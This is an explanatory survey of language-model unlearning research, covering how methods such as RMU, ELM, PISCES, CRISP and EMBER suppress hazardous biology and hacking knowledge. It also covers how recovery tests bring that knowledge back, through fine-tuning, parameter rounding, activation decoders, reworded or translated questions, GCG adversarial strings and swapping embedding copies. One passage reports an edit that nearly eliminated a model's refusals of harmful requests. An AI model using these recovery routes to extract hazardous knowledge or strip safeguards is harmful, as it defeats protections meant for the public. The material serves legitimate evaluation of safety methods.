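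Because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, especially in cybersecurity, Li and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers access to the original model and everyone else access to the edited one.

Kale and Harris also tested RMU on the paired harmful and harmless answers they had used to test gradient ascent. They scored each model by subtracting its harmfulness score from its helpfulness score. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.31 after RMU, compared with 0.62 for a model that had never seen the harmful answers. Ordinary refusal training, the approach unlearning was supposed to improve on, scored 0.43. Their test measures only what a model outputs, so it can't show whether the model trained to refuse still has the harmful knowledge.

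### Removed or scrambled?

The Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark* states that refusals only suppress hazardous knowledge, while unlearning removes it "from the model altogether". Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that unlearning removes the knowledge, but both are weaker than they look.

Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to pick the right answer to WMDP questions from the activations at each layer of the edited models. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, and they conclude that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. However, the classifiers use only activations, which RMU is designed to make uninformative on hazardous text. The parameters could still store facts that the scrambled activations no longer retrieve.

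They also attacked Yi with GCG, a program that searches for a string of odd-looking tokens that makes a model answer a forbidden question. GCG succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the edited model had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. This test covered one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Dang and colleagues also give a reason why the attack would fail even if the knowledge were intact. GCG uses gradients to find which replacement token would help most, but if layer ℓ passes on almost the same vector whatever the prompt, no replacement seems to make any difference.

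Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. When they applied an early version of the method to a model and then fine-tuned it on the hacking texts, its cybersecurity score recovered. They regard such fine-tuning as outside their setting, because a company that keeps the parameters private can apply unlearning last. But the recovery means that RMU doesn't protect a model whose parameters anyone can download.

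Later recovery tests on RMU models supported a similar conclusion, and a post on the forum LessWrong is titled *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as obfuscation and WMDP as a test of suppression. On this evidence, RMU mostly blocks access to knowledge that the model still has.

### What the chosen direction does

Before RMU, Li and colleagues tried to push activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. They found that making the activations longer lowered the score regardless of direction, so they switched to a random vector. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of direction greatly affects everything else the model does.

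They replaced the random vector with one that represents a concept. To find a vector for truthfulness, for instance, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for true answers from those for false ones, and used the classifier's weights as the vector. They then trained the model to produce its original activations plus a multiple of this vector on hazardous text. The table compares concept vectors with random ones. The Llama model is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and all figures are percentages.

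| Concept | What the test counts | Original model | Random vector | Concept vector | WMDP with concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (Zephyr) | True answers chosen | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 28.2 |
| Positive sentiment (Zephyr) | Negative reviews called positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 26.5 |
| Naming capitals (Zephyr) | Capitals given without being asked for | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 27.4 |
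| Refusal (Llama) | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 31.8 |

The original WMDP scores were 54.4 percent for Zephyr and 58.7 percent for Llama, so the models seemed to forget roughly as well as with a random vector. Zephyr could already name 91.5 percent of the capitals when the prompt asked for them, so the new skills were not really new. The vector only made the model name capitals without being asked.

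Unlearning also affects harmless requests, even though the forget loss applies only to texts about biology and hacking. A likely reason is that the retain loss protects only text that resembles Wikipedia, and a user's request to a chatbot doesn't. The effect can also make a model less safe. When the researchers trained Llama to remove the refusal direction from its activations on hazardous text, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1 to 1.9 percent. Its WMDP score also fell, from 58.7 to 38.4, so someone who looked only at the benchmark would have thought the model had become safer.

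A random vector isn't always neutral either. In one run, using one lowered the WMDP score of Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, from 55.7 to 25.3 percent. When asked whether positive reviews were positive or negative, the altered model gave neither answer 93 percent of the time.

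## Tests of whether the knowledge was gone, 2024 to 2026

After unlearning, a model usually stops answering questions about the removed subject. In a *recovery test*, researchers try to bring the knowledge back to find out whether it was removed or only suppressed. They have done this by training the model further, rounding its parameters, reading its activations and rewording the questions.

### What recovery proves

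Suppose that after unlearning, a model scores 30 percent on four-option questions about an obscure war, where guessing would give 25 percent. Researchers then train it briefly on related text, and its score rises to 70 percent. The model may have retained the facts, or the text may have taught them. To find out, the researchers have to give the same training to a model that never knew the facts, ideally the retrained reference. If the reference also reaches 70 percent, the training explains the whole rise. If it reaches only 35 percent, the unlearned model's other 35 points came from something its parameters still held.

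Comparison with a model retrained without the data can reverse a conclusion about whether knowledge remains. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers were retrained from scratch without one category of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They recognized none of that category's pictures at first, but 66 percent on average after one recovery attack. Classifiers that had unlearned the category with a method called SCRUB reached only 24 percent after the same attack, which would have looked like leftover knowledge without the retrained classifiers for comparison.

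*UNO* (2025) makes the same comparison for image generators, after brief retraining on 20 examples. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity photographs.

Pretraining a large language model again just to get a control is too expensive, so researchers try to choose training text that can't contain the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) states this condition explicitly.

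### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test from facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help date the accession of King Juan Carlos I of Spain. They made a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on a random four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining doesn't supply the tested answers, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold such answers. If accuracy on the remaining fifth recovers, the model still held those facts after unlearning.

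Their definition of removal also concerns facts instead of training examples. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the trained parameters, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the true answer, removal is complete when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that nobody could tell from the final parameters which year was correct. It applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

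Deeb and Roger used four datasets of multiple-choice questions:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- MMLU questions, grouped into broad subjects with little overlap
- 785 questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, after they had removed questions that tested skills or might share facts
- the birth years of invented people, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

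The main tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text to keep, and training on wrong answers. Each method was tuned so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5 percent. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth of the facts left out of retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. On the three datasets that test facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent.

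This rate makes recovery look slightly more complete than it was, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent, a model that knew nothing would score 25 percent by guessing and have a recovery rate of 42 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 52.8 percent. After subtracting guesses, about 79 percent of the knowledge would have returned. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model should have kept fell to 25 percent, retraining still restored high accuracy on the event dates.

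For the invented birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was high only for RMU. For the other two methods it was below 35 percent, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. If they are right, benchmarks like TOFU, which also use fine-tuned facts, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge learned in pretraining. However, they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

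The researchers also used the birthdays to run controls. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2 percent after retraining, so the retraining taught it little about the tested people. The researchers also built a model that they knew still contained hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, which lowered accuracy from 98 to 35 percent. Retraining raised it to 83 percent. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, but a failed recovery doesn't prove removal, because retraining might not recover facts that are each hidden in a different place.

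In the first version of the birthday data, a few names mistakenly appeared twice with different years, so the facts were not fully independent, and retraining recovered the forgotten information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. For the pretrained facts, there is no control model that never learned them, so those results depend on the researchers' judgment that the facts are independent.

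### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that retraining can raise a model's TOFU scores even if the model never knew the answers. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on TOFU questions about different people, probably because it had picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A rise in TOFU scores after retraining is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless a control model's scores rise less.

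The prompt strings that attacks like GCG search for can also carry information into a model. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55 percent of about 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that the string itself might contain the answers. By this calculation the answers could fit, but a search would have to pack them almost perfectly. In one experiment, though, such a string did raise the WMDP biology score of a small Llama model that had undergone no unlearning from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The researchers found the string using a copy of the model that had memorized the test.

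The form of the question also affects the score. In another of their tests, a model scored 53.9 percent when it chose a lettered option and 26.3 percent when it wrote the answer.

These objections are weaker when the extra training is tiny. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which an RMU model was trained on a handful of examples from outside the forget set, too few to contain hundreds of separate answers. Its score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the original model.

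### Rounding the parameters

The clearest evidence comes from a test that adds no information at all. *Quantization* stores each parameter with fewer bits, so that a model needs less memory. If the largest parameter in a group has size M, rounding to N bits uses steps of

Δ = M / 2^(N−1)

and moves every parameter to the nearest multiple of Δ. With M = 200, the steps are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changed a parameter from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values become 25, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they become 29.7 and 32.8, and most of it survives. A change d smaller than the step affects the rounded value with a probability of roughly d/Δ, here 3/25, or 12 percent.

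Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, predicted that rounding a model's parameters would undo much of its unlearning, because researchers keep the parameter changes small to avoid damaging the model. The learning rate in MUSE, a standard benchmark, is 30 times smaller than the peak rate used to train Llama 3. The team tested models that had unlearned a set of BBC news articles. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the models' answers to questions about the articles matched the true ones.

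| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | not reported | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, with predictions on retained text held steady | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| Negative preference optimization, with training on retained text | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
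| Negative preference optimization, with predictions held steady | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

When rounded to 4 bits, the retrained model scores 36.0 and the original 54.4. The scores of the four unlearned models are 77 to 96 percent of the way from the retrained model's score to the original's. Rounding cannot add knowledge, and it hardly changed the retrained model, so the unlearned models' parameters must still have held the knowledge. Across their two datasets, Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with methods designed to keep them useful retained 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. Gradient ascent without such protection still scored zero after rounding, but it had also destroyed the model's other knowledge.

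Later results on rounding vary. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding also restored forgotten content on TOFU, while 8-bit rounding did not. The method with the best forgetting score had the largest relative recovery. Its accuracy rose 18.9 times, but only from 0.008 to about 0.15. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), rounding alone recovered little, and changing the method of selecting output words had a far larger effect.

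Some newer methods make changes that survive rounding, including those in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026). Passing this test does not prove that the knowledge was removed, because a large enough change survives rounding whether it deletes a fact or only blocks access to it.

### Reading the hidden layers

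Knowledge can also remain in a model's activations without affecting its answers. In the last step, a language model multiplies its activations by a matrix to get a score sᵢ for each possible token, then computes the probabilities

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Adding the same number to every token's score doesn't change the output probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. So if a fact shifts the activations only in a direction that the output matrix maps to the same number for every token, the activations contain the fact but the output shows no sign of it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Their proof shows that knowledge can be hidden this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

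In one test, a new decoder was trained for each layer of several unlearned models to write out answers from that layer's activations. The decoders were trained on 80 percent of the questions the models were meant to forget and tested on the rest. On TOFU, news articles and WMDP's biology questions, they often recovered answers that the models no longer gave. When asked for the year of an event in one article, one model answered 2004, but the decoder on an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005.

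The results also weaken one argument for RMU, which was that linear classifiers could barely pick the right answers from its activations. Decoders that write whole answers recovered substantially more, and they recovered more from RMU than from two methods with worse multiple-choice scores.

However, Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test a retrained model. They took the decoders' training and test questions from the same forget set, so the decoders may have learned some answers, or patterns in them, during their own training. Two works on unlearning do compare unlearned models with retrained ones. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports that the representations of unlearned image models were all more similar to the original model's than to a retrained model's. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes making this comparison a standard part of evaluation. But similar representations don't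 show how much of the forgotten information anyone could read from them.

### Rewording the questions

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether removed knowledge could be recovered. Microsoft Research publicized it on November 30, 2026, in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* The researchers taught the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about all of TOFU's authors, then used four methods to remove its knowledge of two of them. A second model reworded each of the 40 questions about these two authors in eight styles and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

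| Method | Forget quality | Trials with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternatives | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget quality and leakage can differ this much because they measure different things. Forget quality compares a model's answer probabilities with the retrained model's, and with only 40 questions, this test detects only large differences. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 measures on models that handle images and text. The same kind of test best distinguished models that had seen the target knowledge from models that had not, but it did less well when the researchers rounded the models' parameters or retrained the models.

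The leakage figures are also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues had one person review ten replies, and the automatic check was right about seven. It missed one leak and counted two wrong answers as leaks. One of those wrong answers, which scored 0.739, gave an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, but in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer.

A model that had never seen these authors would probably produce similar details, and it might guess some facts correctly. The paper's main example is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which his name suggests. Other leaks are harder to explain as guesses. For example, one model reproduced word for word a sentence saying that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Gupta and colleagues don't report a leakage rate for a model trained without the two authors, so it is unclear how much of the 72.8 to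 84.3 percent is recovered knowledge. The result also covers only one small model and two fictional authors.

Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced leaks in 2.95 percent of trials. This figure may be too low, because it depends on how many words a reply shares with the reference answer, and a correct reply in another language may share few. German had the most leaks, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none.

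### When suppression might be enough

Some owners only need to stop a model from giving certain answers to ordinary users. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, match each threat to the depth of forgetting it requires. They consider suppression enough to stop a model from reprinting copyrighted text. In their view, memorized personal data requires changes to the representations, and hazardous knowledge requires a result equivalent to retraining, which none of the methods they reviewed achieves. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) considers users who can't access the parameters and don't intend to attack the model, so it doesn't matter to them that further training could bring the knowledge back.

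But ordinary use includes asking the same question many times. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues measured a leakage score of 26.7 for the original model's usual answers and 18.6 after negative preference optimization. The expected leakage over 64 random answers was 84.3 before unlearning and 75.9 after. Some of the increase is luck, since 64 attempts allow many guesses, but a popular service might easily answer a question that often. Quantization doesn't require an attacker either, since companies routinely round a model's parameters to make it cheaper to run, and they could undo their own unlearning without noticing.

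Making recovery slower or harder can be useful even if the knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require complete removal, but they warn that people tend to overestimate how well a model resists attack. They note that the speed of relearning can't show whether knowledge is gone, because some methods are designed to slow down fine-tuning. When they tested one such method, RepNoise, they used a wider search over training settings to raise accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model.

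*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested could prevent a model from relearning WMDP's biology material, given a thorough enough search over learning rates. Combining unlearning with a method that slows training increased resistance to relearning. The delay offers less protection if anyone can download the model, because one person who restores the knowledge can share the result.

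## Editing the parts of a model that encode a concept, 2024 to 2026

RMU scrambles the activations that reach a model's later layers, but recovery tests suggest that most of the facts remain in the weights. Other methods try to find where a model encodes a concept and change the weights there. Unlike a filter that runs alongside the model, such an edit stays in the model when somebody downloads it. It should also spare related subjects if the model encodes them elsewhere.

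### ELM and the model as its own classifier

ELM, short for Erasure of Language Memory, relies on a language model's ability to tell an expert's writing from a beginner's. As *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* describes it, the program puts one of two sentences in front of a text about bioweapons. One sentence attributes the text to a specialist and the other to a novice. Tokens that become likelier after the first sentence probably depend on knowledge of the subject. If P(x) is the model's ordinary probability for the next token x, ELM trains the model towards

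P_new(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | specialist)]^η

This adapts the formula that Gandikota and colleagues used to steer image generators away from a concept. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "plasmid" with probability 0.6 and "stuff" with 0.4. After the specialist sentence the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice sentence they are 0.4 and 0.6. With η = 1, the formula multiplies each original probability by the ratio of its novice probability to its specialist probability, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "plasmid" and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for "stuff". Rescaled to sum to 1, these give "stuff" a probability of 80 percent. The main experiments used η = 500, which multiplies a token's original probability by about 145 before rescaling if the token is just 1 percent more likely after the novice sentence than after the specialist one.

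ELM trains a small LoRA correction in a few early layers, where previous research had located factual knowledge, while keeping the model's predictions on other text steady. In the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, it lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.4 to 29.7 percent, about as much as RMU did, and MMLU fell from 58.5 to 56.6. Training the same layers without the LoRA restriction cut MMLU to 45.2. ELM also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose biology score fell from 82.4 to 33.7 percent while MMLU fell by 2.5 points. On multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, ELM lowered Llama 2's score from 66.4 to 38.3 percent. The model that Eldan and Russinovich had published still scored 58.6 percent on these questions, even though it described Harry Potter as a British actor.

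The edited Zephyr writes more naturally about the removed subject than the RMU version does, judged by how well a second language model could predict the text. This measure is imperfect because repetitive text is also predictable, and every edited version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored better than the original. Fluent text can also be nonsense. When asked about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, the edited Zephyr rambled about computer viruses and the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*.

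*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* aims for a model to act as if it had never heard of the concept. For smaller models, however, the training includes a stock sentence that calls the concept harmful and suggests changing the topic. One resulting answer to a question about vaccines included the words "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". A model that can recognize a subject as dangerous still has the concept, even if it has lost facts about it.

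When the researchers trained the edited Zephyr on the hazardous texts again, its biology score rose from 29.7 to 42.2 percent. Corrected for guessing, the new score is about 44 percent of the original model's. Some of the regained knowledge may have come from the texts themselves, but a wider search over training settings might have recovered more.

### Sparse autoencoders

ELM adjusts its chosen layers without identifying which directions within them belong to the concept. Picking out single neurons (individual numbers in the activations) doesn't solve this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects and one subject activates many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites a list of activations h as a combination of a few *features*, which it selects from a dictionary of thousands:

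a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The list a gives the strength of each feature. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from the rest. Training lowers

‖ĥ − h‖² + λ · Σ|aᵢ|

The first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalizes using many features or strong ones.

Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network can rebuild the activations exactly with 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or with 5 units of the third alone. The second term is smaller when the network uses only the third direction, so training favors that option. If the third direction stands for viruses, the network has found a concept that neither neuron represents by itself.

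Training doesn't specify what a network's features mean, so researchers work out each feature's meaning afterwards, from the texts that activate it or the tokens it makes the model predict.

### PISCES: taking features out of the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to a model's weights. Its method, PISCES, edits the feedforward blocks, whose output is a sum

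a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each vᵢ is a fixed list of weights and aᵢ measures how strongly the input activates neuron i. Because the output is a combination of the weight vectors, an autoencoder trained on outputs can split up the vectors too.

The program first multiplies each feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens that the feature promotes. It selects features whose tokens mostly belong to the concept, and the researchers check the selection by hand. The program then rewrites only the weight vectors in which a selected feature is strong, because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error.

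With the directions from the example above, a weight vector of (3, 5) consists of 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) and 1 unit of (0, 1). Deleting the first feature would leave (0, 1), and the neuron would no longer contribute to the concept. PISCES instead gives the feature a negative strength, which earlier work had found more effective. With a strength of −5, the new vector is (−3, −3), and the neuron pushes the model away from the concept.

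The researchers removed 11 concepts, including baseball, guns, uranium and Harry Potter, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They asked 50 open questions per concept and had another language model mark the answers. Neighboring questions covered similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. To test relearning, they trained each edited model on text about the concept without the answers. All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

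| Model and method | Concept | Neighboring subjects | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES removes about as much as the next-best method, given margins of error of three to four points. Its lead in resisting relearning is much larger than those margins, though relearning still restored more than half of the original accuracy. All three methods left the models about as good at following ordinary instructions as before.

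### CRISP: training features to stay silent

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to choose which features to train against. It runs two sets of texts through the model, such as abstracts on expert virology and on general biology, and counts the tokens in each set that activate each feature. It takes the features with the largest difference in counts, then keeps those whose total activation is at least three times as high on the virology texts as on the general biology texts. This selection is automatic, whereas PISCES needs a person to check the features.

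CRISP then trains a LoRA correction with the loss

L = α · L_unlearn + β · L_retain + γ · L_coherence

L_unlearn is the average strength of the selected features on the virology texts, plus a multiple of the average over all features. L_retain measures how far the activations on general biology have moved from the original model's. L_coherence does the same for 20 harmless sentences about virology, such as an explanation of how vaccines work, so that the model can still write about the subject. The three terms have weights of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01, respectively.

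The next table shows results for hazardous biology. School biology covers high-school and college questions that the model should still answer correctly. A language model rated the fluency of responses to biology prompts from 0 to 2. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | School biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
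| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP preserved nearly all of the school biology. When asked to continue "Viral replication requires host cells", the Llama model edited with CRISP correctly wrote about viral proteins. After RMU it produced a jumble of short words, and after ELM it wrote "blah blah blah" and declined to discuss the topic. CRISP's advantage did not extend to Harry Potter, where it removed more from Llama than RMU did but left the model less fluent.

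CRISP trains a model to reduce the features that a fixed autoencoder detects, so the model could in principle satisfy the loss by encoding the same facts in a form the autoencoder misses. Gender erasure had the same problem, since a new classifier found gender information that the old one no longer could. Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether CRISP withstands relearning, and they describe its resistance to extraction as an open question. Another group tested that resistance in June 2026.

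### The embedding matrix

RMU, PISCES and CRISP all change the layers that process text but leave the *embedding matrix* unchanged. This matrix comes before the first layer and holds a list of numbers for each token. In an edited model, the numbers for "Hogwarts" therefore still link it to "Dumbledore" and "Hermione". Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that this helps models relearn what they have lost, and that lasting removal requires precise changes to the embeddings as well.

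Their method, EMBER, takes the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 about other things. It approximates the embedding e of each token t as a sum of shared directions zᵢ:

e_t ≈ Y₁ₜ·z₁ + Y₂ₜ·z₂ + …

Only 1 percent of the tokens may use any one direction, so a direction tends to collect related tokens. The program keeps directions that are, on average, at least twice as strong in tokens found only in the concept sentences as in tokens found only in the other sentences. A language model then describes each group of tokens without being told the concept, and a second query checks whether the description matches the concept. EMBER multiplies the contribution of the matching directions by δ and subtracts the result from the concept's tokens.

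With δ = 1, the subtraction exactly cancels the concept's contribution. Larger values usually removed the concept more thoroughly, with rapid gains up to about 50. If an embedding contains 2 units of a Harry Potter direction, δ = 50 changes that to −98. Like PISCES, EMBER often reverses a concept's contribution instead of setting it to zero.

Suslik and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on the embeddings, with much weaker results. One trained on Gemma's ordinary activations had usable features for only four of eight concepts. Its features for Harry Potter covered magic and witchcraft in general, while EMBER found the characters' names. Autoencoders trained on the embeddings had features for more concepts but still removed far less, probably because the embedding matrix has only one example per token.

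The choice of direction matters more than the choice of tokens. Llama 3.1 originally answered 84.4 percent of multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts correctly. EMBER alone reduced its accuracy to 45.8 percent, while adding random noise to the same embeddings reduced it to 76.9 percent and replacing them with the average embedding reduced it to 69.6 percent.

EMBER works best with a method that edits the later layers. The researchers combined it with RMU, CRISP and their own SNMF, which uses a similar factorization to find features in the feedforward blocks and removes those features' directions from the weights. They then trained the Llama models on text that discussed each concept but omitted the answers. The last column is calculated from their figures, with lucky guesses subtracted.

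| Method | Score after removal (%) | Score after relearning (%) | Share of original knowledge after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 76% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 37% |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 86% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 45% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 17% |

On this evidence, CRISP alone resists relearning no better than RMU, and editing the embeddings helps both considerably. This doesn't prove that embedding edits are necessary, since a better edit of the later layers might work as well. The researchers also tested only one relearning setting, although accuracy had stopped rising by the end of it. An embedding pushed far past zero by an edit may simply take longer to restore, whatever the later layers still contain.

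An attacker might not need to train the model to recover the concept. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, but EMBER edits only the input copy. Suslik and colleagues point out that someone with the parameters could replace it with the intact output copy. This doesn't work on models with separate input and output matrices. EMBER also edits only English tokens, so a question in another language might bypass it.

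### Writing an answer and recognizing it

ELM, PISCES and CRISP each did best overall in their own developers' experiments, and the order of the other methods changes from one paper to the next. For example, RMU removed less biology knowledge than ELM from Llama 3 in ELM's experiments, but more than ELM from Llama 3.1 in CRISP's. The papers also differ in subjects, question formats and tuning, so their results don't establish a ranking.

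Suslik and colleagues ran the same test on three of the methods, using eight everyday concepts and Llama 3.1. They tuned each method to lower the model's multiple-choice scores, then also asked the model open questions. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Concept, multiple choice | Concept, open questions | Neighboring subjects, multiple choice | Neighboring subjects, open questions |
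|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
| RMU | 25.2 | 4.8 | 74.8 | 39.5 |
| CRISP | 38.3 | 5.5 | 72.8 | 34.2 |
| PISCES | 51.5 | 5.3 | 82.0 | 40.0 |
| RMU with EMBER | 21.2 | 9.0 | 77.5 | 53.5 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 28.2 | 9.7 | 73.0 | 50.7 |
| PISCES with EMBER | 33.5 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 53.0 |

After PISCES, the model could hardly write a correct answer but still picked it from a list about half the time. Much of the knowledge must therefore have remained, which fits PISCES's method of making a feature suppress the concept.

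The damage to neighboring subjects depends heavily on which kind of forgetting the researchers aim for, and PISCES looked precise mainly when it removed less of the concept. When they tuned it on open questions, Llama kept 83 percent of its original accuracy on open questions about neighboring subjects, close to the figure PISCES's developers had reported. But its multiple-choice score on the concept itself fell only from 86.2 to 76.0 percent. Tuning on multiple-choice questions lowered that score to 51.5 percent, still about twice what guessing would give, but Llama then kept only 51 percent of its original accuracy on open questions about neighboring subjects.

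### One concept in many places, many concepts in one place

Models store a concept in several places. In Llama's feedforward blocks, Suslik and colleagues found an average of 90 features that responded to a given concept, from 28 for the Republic of Ireland to 146 for Covid-19, and another two or three in the embeddings. The exact counts mean little because they depend on how many features the program is told to look for, but the features were spread over many layers. Relearning gives more direct evidence. Editing the embeddings as well as the feedforward blocks halved the knowledge that came back, so editing the feedforward blocks alone must have left some behind. The PISCES paper adds that attention layers, which its method doesn't edit, probably store some knowledge too.

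Many concepts also share the same weights. A model represents far more concepts than a layer has activations, so their directions have to overlap. If the directions of two concepts are at an angle θ, completely removing the first also removes a share cos²θ of the second one's squared length. That share is 25 percent at 60 degrees and 81 percent at about 26 degrees.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of damage after gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. When models forgot certain people and things, their knowledge of others with strongly overlapping representations fell about four times as much as their knowledge of unrelated ones. The study did not test any methods that edit features, which are meant to avoid such damage.

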